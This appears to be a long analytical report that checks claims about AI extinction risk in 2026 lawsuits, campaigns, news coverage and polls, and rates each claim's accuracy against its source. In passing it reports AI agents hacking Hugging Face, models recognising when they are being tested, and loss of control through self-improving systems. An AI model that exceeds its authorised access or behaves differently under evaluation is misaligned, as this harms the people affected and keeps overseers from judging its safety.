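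| Lawyers' main text, June 2023 | "surveyed AI experts", with no number | "killing everyone on board" | "over half" |

Overstating the number of respondents as 738 instead of 162 makes little difference. AI Impacts chose the 162 at random, so their answers are a fair guide to what all 738 would have said, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Harari and colleagues made a subtler change by leaving out the cause named in the survey question. Another random group, 149 people by Sundin's count, estimated the risk from "future AI advances" in general. Their median was 5 percent, so fewer than half of them said 10 percent or more. The essay used wording close to this general question but reported the result of the question that named a cause. The change mattered because respondents had given the narrower danger the higher probability, though Harari and colleagues may have thought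 it was harmless.

The lawyers then changed "half" to "over half", although they quoted "half" in their footnote. By Sundin's count the share was exactly half, so this was a slight exaggeration.

The lawyers' change to the outcome matters much more. In the essay, the plane and the survey are in separate paragraphs, and only the imaginary passengers are certain to die in a crash. The lawyers merged the two, so the researchers seem to be estimating the chance that everyone dies. Readers have to check the footnote to learn that the survey also counted futures in which people survive but are left powerless.

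This can change the share a lot, because 10 percent was a popular answer. Suppose that 30 of the 81 people answered exactly 10 percent, and that each of them meant 9 percent for extinction and 1 percent for a takeover that people survive. Then at most 51 of the 162 people, or 31 percent, would have given extinction at least a 10 percent chance. Nobody knows the real figure, because the survey didn't ask about extinction separately.

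#### Other versions of the same statistic

Sundin found the claim in several other places. Harris's website said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would "go extinct from their inability to control AI". This version includes the cause, which the essay left out, but omits disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark omitted both in *Time*, writing that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction".

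Aza Raskin, one of the essay's authors, was more careful on television. In an interview described in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he cited a survey in which nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This closely matches the responses to the survey's question about long-run effects, where 48 percent gave such an answer. He left out only the question's assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. He then repeated the plane analogy, in which "50% of the engineers" predict that the plane might kill everyone.

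Sundin objects that in 2023 nobody had built the superintelligence that people feared or knew how to build it. He compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. His objection is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe.

In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) used the comparison again, with a hypothetical Boeing head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version is fairer to its source because it concerns one person, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems, and his estimate was about everyone dying.

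### What the companies' leaders said

The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. According to Bot Mutiny, they write that Sam Altman "announced" in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They cite a 2024 article published by a Stanford research institute, whereas the privacy lawyers had cited a June 2015 *Business Insider* report on whether start-ups were in a "mega bubble".

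Altman was almost certainly joking. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and after predicting the end of the world he said there would be great companies in the meantime. Both complaints also leave out the words "sort of", which made the remark even looser. The nonprofits do quote the part about companies, but CBS News left it out of its report on their suit, so its readers had little chance of recognising the joke.

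The nonprofits also use a better quotation from the same year, in which Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was serious and was writing about extinction, but he didn't say how likely it was, and the greatest threat could still be a small one.

The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's statement from September 2025 that there was about a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that he made it at an Axios event in Washington, where he also gave a 75 percent chance of a very good result. The two figures leave no chance of an outcome in between, so he probably meant them as a rough contrast. Mint says "really, really badly" covers the destabilisation of society, existential threats and severe misuse, though this may be the newspaper's interpretation. By that definition, the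 25 percent includes events that most people would survive.

The nonprofits quote Amodei correctly, but others have used his figure less carefully. Axios lists it among statements by influential people who "echoed" Hubinger's view that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10 percent. Amodei had given neither a figure for extinction nor a deadline.

The nonprofits go further when they paraphrase the companies' views. They write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extremely devastating outcomes, including the possible death of everyone on earth, according to Athrappully (2026). Amodei's 25 percent could fairly be called high odds of something terrible, but it doesn't separate out the risk of extinction. Hubinger's estimate does, but he gave it as his own view, not Anthropic's.

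According to the complaint, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is one of the defendants, said in a 2023 interview that AI could destroy civilisation. This is probably his April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News, in which he said that AI had the potential to destroy civilisation and that the probability, however small people might think it, was not trivial. Fortune (2023) reported other remarks from that year, in which he warned that AI would hit people "like an asteroid" and that there was a chance it would "go Terminator". The plaintiffs' "could" fairly reflects his hedging. But millions of people might survive the collapse of civilisation, so the interview is weaker support for a claim about extinction.

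### Does OpenAI "concede" an existential risk?

Florida's lawyers wrote in their September 2026 request for an injunction that ChatGPT was "not just any service" but one that "Defendants themselves concede poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind" (quoted in WUSF, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

WUSF reports that the state pointed to Paul Christiano's September warning about loss of control. Christiano is closer to the case than an outside critic because he sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which the Florida Attorney General has also sued. But he was speaking for himself about rapid progress in AI, not about ChatGPT as people use it now, so his warning was not a concession by OpenAI about its own conduct or product.

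Christiano also did not predict extinction. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control permanently if developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and as saying that in that case "most people could die". Florida's lawyers restated this as a danger to the survival of humankind and left out the condition.

The state has better evidence in Altman, whom it sued personally. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which assumes some risk of extinction from AI. Florida could accurately have written that Altman concedes *advanced AI* poses a risk of extinction. That claim would be less useful to the state, because most of the orders it wants concern a chatbot already on sale.

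### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's IPO filings contain a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The nonprofits cite a 10 November filing, but the warning is older. Reuters saw a draft prospectus in September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) covered the public version in October.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems might pose these risks if developers built and ran them without enough safeguards and oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company gave no probability, but it considered the danger greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

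American law requires a company that offers shares to the public to disclose the important risks of buying them. If the shares lost value after an AI accident, investors could sue over a risk the company had left out, but few would sue because a warning had been too gloomy. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote risks and little reason to add numbers that might later look wrong.

Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for its safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". It also warns about accidents caused by competitors, since these might turn the public against the whole industry. A sentence about the fate of humanity can appear next to one about losing key staff because both describe ways a shareholder might lose money.

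Companies commonly list a wide range of risks, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But that practice doesn't fully explain the length of Anthropic's risk section. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's draft, or 31 percent. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks, or 14 percent. Part of the difference may come from SpaceX's rocket business, which doesn't raise the same questions as AI.

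Anthropic also benefits from discussing the danger. Its founders tell investors in their letter that they set up the company largely to secure AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, so the warning helps to explain why anyone should want Anthropic in particular to succeed. That doesn't make the warning insincere, but readers can't treat it as an admission the company made only because the law required it.

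Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction. They quote the phrase "existential risks", which usually also includes permanent loss of control. In their complaint, the nonprofits use a different passage, about an incident too costly for all insurers together to cover, and they represent it correctly.

The admissions in the filing that have fewer conditions seem more useful to the nonprofits, because they directly support the plaintiffs' argument that the companies can't reliably control what they build. Anthropic says its models may recognise when it is testing them, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also says AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

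### Claims that make the danger look smaller

Sundin was right that far fewer than 700 people had answered the question about loss of control, but he was wrong to write that it had "a response rate of 4 percent". He divided the 162 answers by all 4,271 people whom AI Impacts had contacted, although most of the 738 respondents never saw the question. The real response rate was 17 percent, which is four times his figure but still low enough to worry about.

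Sundin also suggested that one might as well report that twice as many researchers expect a good outcome as a bad one. Asked about long-run effects, 20 percent of respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance, and 9 percent said the same of an extremely bad one. Sundin meant this partly as a parody and warned against drawing such conclusions. Still, the comparison doesn't contradict the campaigners, because people can expect a good outcome and still warn about the risk of extinction.

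Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that this median of 5 percent doesn't mean that about 5 percent of researchers expect such an outcome. That misreading is easy to make, and it is reassuring because it suggests that only a small group of pessimists is concerned.

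Scientific American headlined its critical article on a later round of the survey "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", but the critics it quotes object mainly to the questions. To show that the survey exaggerated researchers' fears, they would need evidence that other researchers, or the same ones asked better questions, would give lower estimates of the risk.

Company leaders who want a calmer debate tend to avoid the surveys. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported in April that Chris Lehane of OpenAI was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, at a time when some of them faced personal attacks. That is a reasonable request, but a company can use less frightening language without having any reason to lower a high estimate of the risk.

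Mark Zuckerberg's August post reflects researchers' hopes about AI but leaves out their worries. Many of the optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey also saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Claim by claim

In this table, a claim is "accurate" if its source supports it as worded, "stretched" if the source supports only a weaker version, and "wrong" if the source contradicts it. The verdicts are about how people used their sources, not whether AI is dangerous.

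| Claim | Where | Source | What the source supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of surveyed experts see at least a 10% chance of everyone dying | Clarkson Law Firm, complaint, 2023 | Harari and colleagues | Half of one random group, for extinction or similar disempowerment | Stretched |
| Half of over 700 researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI | Harari and colleagues | AI Impacts, 2022 survey | Half of 162, for loss of control; fewer than half of 149, for AI in general | Stretched |
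| Half of AI researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance | Tegmark in *Time*, quoted in Sundin | Same survey | The question also counted disempowerment | Stretched |
| Nearly half see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Raskin's interview, in *Video Link* | Same survey | 48%, assuming that machines come to surpass people at every task | Accurate |
| Leading experts think OpenAI's *products* "should be prioritized" alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Clarkson Law Firm, press release, 2023 | Apparently the Center for AI Safety's statement | The signatories wanted to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Wrong |
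| Altman "announced" that AI would probably end the world | Nonprofits' complaint, in Bot Mutiny | Remark from 2015 | He said it, almost certainly as a joke | Stretched |
| Amodei sees a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" | Same complaint | Axios event, 2025 | The same words, which cover more than extinction | Accurate |
| Musk said AI could destroy civilisation | Same complaint, in Athrappully | Interview, 2023 | A possibility, with no figure | Accurate |
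| The companies assign "intolerably high odds" to outcomes that include everyone dying | Same complaint, in Athrappully | Leaders' and employees' statements | Some individuals give high odds, mostly for broader outcomes | Stretched |
| OpenAI and Altman "concede" that ChatGPT poses an existential risk | Florida's motion, in WUSF | Statements by Christiano and others | Concern about future AI; Altman has accepted that AI poses some risk of extinction | Stretched |
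| An AI incident could cost more than all insurers can cover | Nonprofits' complaint, in Athrappully | Anthropic's filing, November 2026 | The same, as a risk to investors | Accurate |
| The survey question had a 4% response rate | Sundin | AI Impacts, 2022 survey | 17% replied; a random part of them saw the question | Wrong |
| The survey "exaggerates" apocalyptic risks | Scientific American, headline | Critics of the survey | Some researchers find the questions vague or slanted | Stretched |

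### How the framing differs from the evidence

The plaintiffs usually represent expert opinion accurately when they say AI "could" cause human extinction. They overstate certainty mainly with verbs such as "announced", "admit" and "concede", which make a guess about the future sound like a fact that the speaker had been hiding. Experts often stress that they are guessing. As Axios notes, a researcher who says 10 percent may be expressing great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

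When lawsuits and campaigns change the outcome that experts described, they nearly always change it towards extinction. This may not be deliberate, since "everyone dies" is shorter and easier to picture than "permanent and severe disempowerment". But the longer phrase includes futures in which billions of people are alive, and that difference matters to someone deciding how much to spend on bunkers or vaccines.

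Lawsuits and campaigns often leave out the time frame too. The 2022 question had no deadline, so a respondent could have been thinking of the year 2200, whereas a passenger boarding a plane is in danger today. Florida's word "poses" also turns a warning about later systems into a claim about the present. However, a deadline alone doesn't make a statistic informative. Fortune reported that almost half of the chief executives surveyed at a Yale meeting in 2023 thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. That result includes a period but no probability, and chief executives aren't necessarily experts on AI.

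Lawyers and campaigners leave out disagreement among experts more often than anything else. A lawyer has no duty to make the other side's case in a complaint, and the defendants can be expected to make it, but readers of an essay or a website usually see only one side. On the 2022 question about long-run effects, 25 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48 percent gave it at least 10 percent. A sceptic could accurately quote only the first figure, and a campaigner only the second. Reporting both, along with the 27 percent who were in between, takes only one more clause.

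## How have extinction claims changed public opinion and politics?

Most Americans were already telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity before a resignation at Anthropic made the idea world news in September 2026. The resignation gave politicians insiders to quote, and several politicians quickly took up the subject. It is harder to show that the resignation changed many people's minds or any laws.

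### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press told him privately that they were afraid.

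Coxon was reporting what other people thought could happen and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent "within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Some news sites soon merged the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's 10 percent estimate to Coxon and combines it with Coxon's 2030 deadline, although the article credits Hubinger. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributes Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4.4 percent would fall before the end of 2030,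 so Chen's headline more than doubles the risk for that period.

Both men also said today's models were not the problem. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, as quoted in International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill*. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

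*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. By the end of the week, the posts had 164.8 million views, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*.

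### Why this warning spread

Earlier warnings from insiders had drawn far fewer views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, so seniority doesn't explain the difference.

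Lichtenberg's first explanation is that Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. Opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them. But Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate objections, and someone can hold one without the other.

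His second explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and an accident of timing can start it. If that happened here, the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right.

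Two more ordinary causes may have mattered as much. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave readers a real event to connect with the warning. Coxon's colleagues also backed him under their own names while still working at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He said he was speaking for himself (LBC, *'They're gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

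### How company leaders answered

Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that weekend in a CNN interview, saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. A year earlier he had put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent, but this time he refused to give a number because he said a single figure made the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance would be very low if the industry and governments chose well, and could be higher than Hubinger's figure if they chose badly.

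Amodei is right that the outcome depends on people's choices, but a government still has to guess which choices they will make. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 2 percent if companies are careful and 40 percent if they race, and that each is equally likely. The overall risk is then 21 percent, whether or not anyone calculates it.

Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and by 17 September The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) was reporting that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Some later reports wrongly date the leaders' calls to October. Coxon brought the campaign for a slowdown far more attention, but he did not start it, since the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" had come out in July.

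Paul Christiano made his statement on the risk of losing control of AI the day after Coxon's. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and was returning to join its foundation's board and safety committee, according to Axios.

Christiano's warning was more qualified than that week's headlines. He expected people to lose control permanently only if developers built superintelligence without better alignment, and he wrote that most people could then die, not that everyone would. Unusually, he published the warning while accepting responsibility for overseeing the company he was criticising.

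### The charge of marketing

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Claims that a technology might end the world can also make it seem valuable.

The charge is fairly weak against Coxon himself. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. In November he called them "blood money" and admitted to a Stanford audience that he liked money, then promised a few days later to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He would have been more convincing if he had done that in September,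 but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price.

Anthropic didn't obviously profit either. Axios had written in September that the share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. In November investors bought in at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by the end of the first day of trading the company was valued at $1.3 trillion. Many other things affect a share price, so these figures don't settle whether Anthropic profited. The sale does show that investors will put enormous sums into a company whose own staff say its technology might kill everyone.

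In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that the insiders are sincere but thinks they are wrong. He calls Coxon a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, since Coxon worked at both, and defends him against false stories about his career. But he argues that building AI models doesn't teach anyone how wars work or how a society would respond to an attack. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over, he says, someone would have to explain how they would kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone in the insiders' camp explain this well. RAND's study did try to work out the steps, and it found the requirements very demanding.

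Marcus also blames people who warn of doom for making the leading AI companies richer, arguing that each warning attracts more investment. This is harder to accept without figures, because revenue at these companies was growing quickly over the same period, and that alone would attract investors.

A writer in Fortune (2026) who otherwise admired Coxon's post complained instead that it gave ordinary readers nothing to do. Coxon had addressed his main appeal to other researchers. By November his emphasis had changed, and he told the news agency AFP that the danger was "a political problem now, not a technical problem". He was speaking outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

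### What the polls asked

In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

Campaign groups also pay for polls. In autumn 2025, shortly before publishing its call for a ban on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of those surveyed, 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Even if the survey was well run, the sponsor chose the question, and few people will say they want a powerful technology before anyone knows it is safe.

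| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | Yahoo News |
| Same | Same | Likelihood that AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% somewhat or very likely | Yahoo News |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% only when proven safe, or never | Future of Life Institute, a campaign group |
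| Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults, online | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Politico |
| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 September | Americans nationwide | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University |

The three results on human survival rise from 53 to 63 to 73 percent, but the questions also became easier to say yes to, so the rise may not reflect a change in opinion. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction would hardly call it likely, might call it a moderate risk, and would almost certainly be concerned. To learn whether Coxon's resignation changed opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after it.

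News reports about the polls also contain errors. TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* says that 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 called the risk moderate. In The Blaze's breakdown, only 29 percent of people on the left did. The 70 percent figure is close to the 72 percent who saw *at least* a moderate risk (17 + 26 + 29).

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether the public is more worried about AI than experts are. In the YouGov poll, 53 percent of Americans called the destruction of humanity likely. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26 percent of AI researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 25 percent chance, so at most 26 percent can have thought it more likely than not. This comparison suggests that Americans are more worried only if they use "somewhat likely" to mean a chance above 50 percent, and many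 may not. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for numbers, the public seemed less worried than the experts. The median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster much smaller than extinction, while the median expert gave 62 percent.

People can also hold these fears without acting on them. Of the chatbot users in the YouGov poll, 85 percent found the chatbots at least somewhat helpful. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 48 percent wanted a pause in development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. According to TRT Haber, the pause option also included the opinion that AI was already good enough, which may have put off people who wanted a pause for other reasons. The poll offered no option between pausing and continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred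 to slow development without stopping it.

Among both Republicans and Democrats, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 percent of Democrats favoured a pause, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. About half of all respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

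Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", complained in 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms companies were already causing. Critics repeated the complaint after Coxon's post. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

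They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various harms. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias or misinformation.

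The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed as high as before. Participants generally worried much more about the immediate harms. Quinnipiac University found something similar in September 2026, after weeks of coverage of extinction. Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university.

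This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, that frightening stories make people worry less about other problems. It can't show what happens where attention is strictly limited. A survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for every item, but a Senate committee that uses its only AI hearing of the month to discuss superintelligence can't use it for biased hiring software, and an editor has only one lead story. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas newspaper readers in September 2026 saw such headlines for weeks. Researchers could test whether extinction claims displace other harms from politics and the news by counting hearings, bills and articles on each kind of harm before and after that month.

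Florida's case against OpenAI is one small reason to doubt even the stronger version. In its September motion, Florida warned of the end of civilisation, but five of its six requests were about children's data, misleading claims and other ordinary consumer problems.

### What officials did with the claims

That motion is also an example of officials using the claims. WLRN reported that the state's lawyers quoted Coxon's charge that the companies were "gambling with our lives" twenty days after he made it. The resignation may have encouraged the state to seek limits on new models, but the lawyers also relied on the Hugging Face attack, and nobody outside the attorney general's office can say which mattered more.

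In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech announcing the government body that is now the AI Security Institute. He also said people need not lose sleep over the risk. His government had promised £100 million for a task force on advanced AI that April, a month before the statement appeared. The extinction claim therefore helped him justify and expand a policy he had already begun.

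Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg considers this response faster and more bipartisan than the responses to earlier warnings. But Lichtenberg also writes that Sanders "has been working" on legislation, which suggests that the senator started before Coxon resigned. Cruz's remark also doesn't mean that he would vote for a ban.

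President Trump dismissed talk of AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy, according to TRT Haber, and argued that slowing down would help China. Someone who thinks the danger is real could still oppose an American slowdown if they expected China to carry on and build the dangerous system itself. Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies later that month, but it does not require them to slow down.
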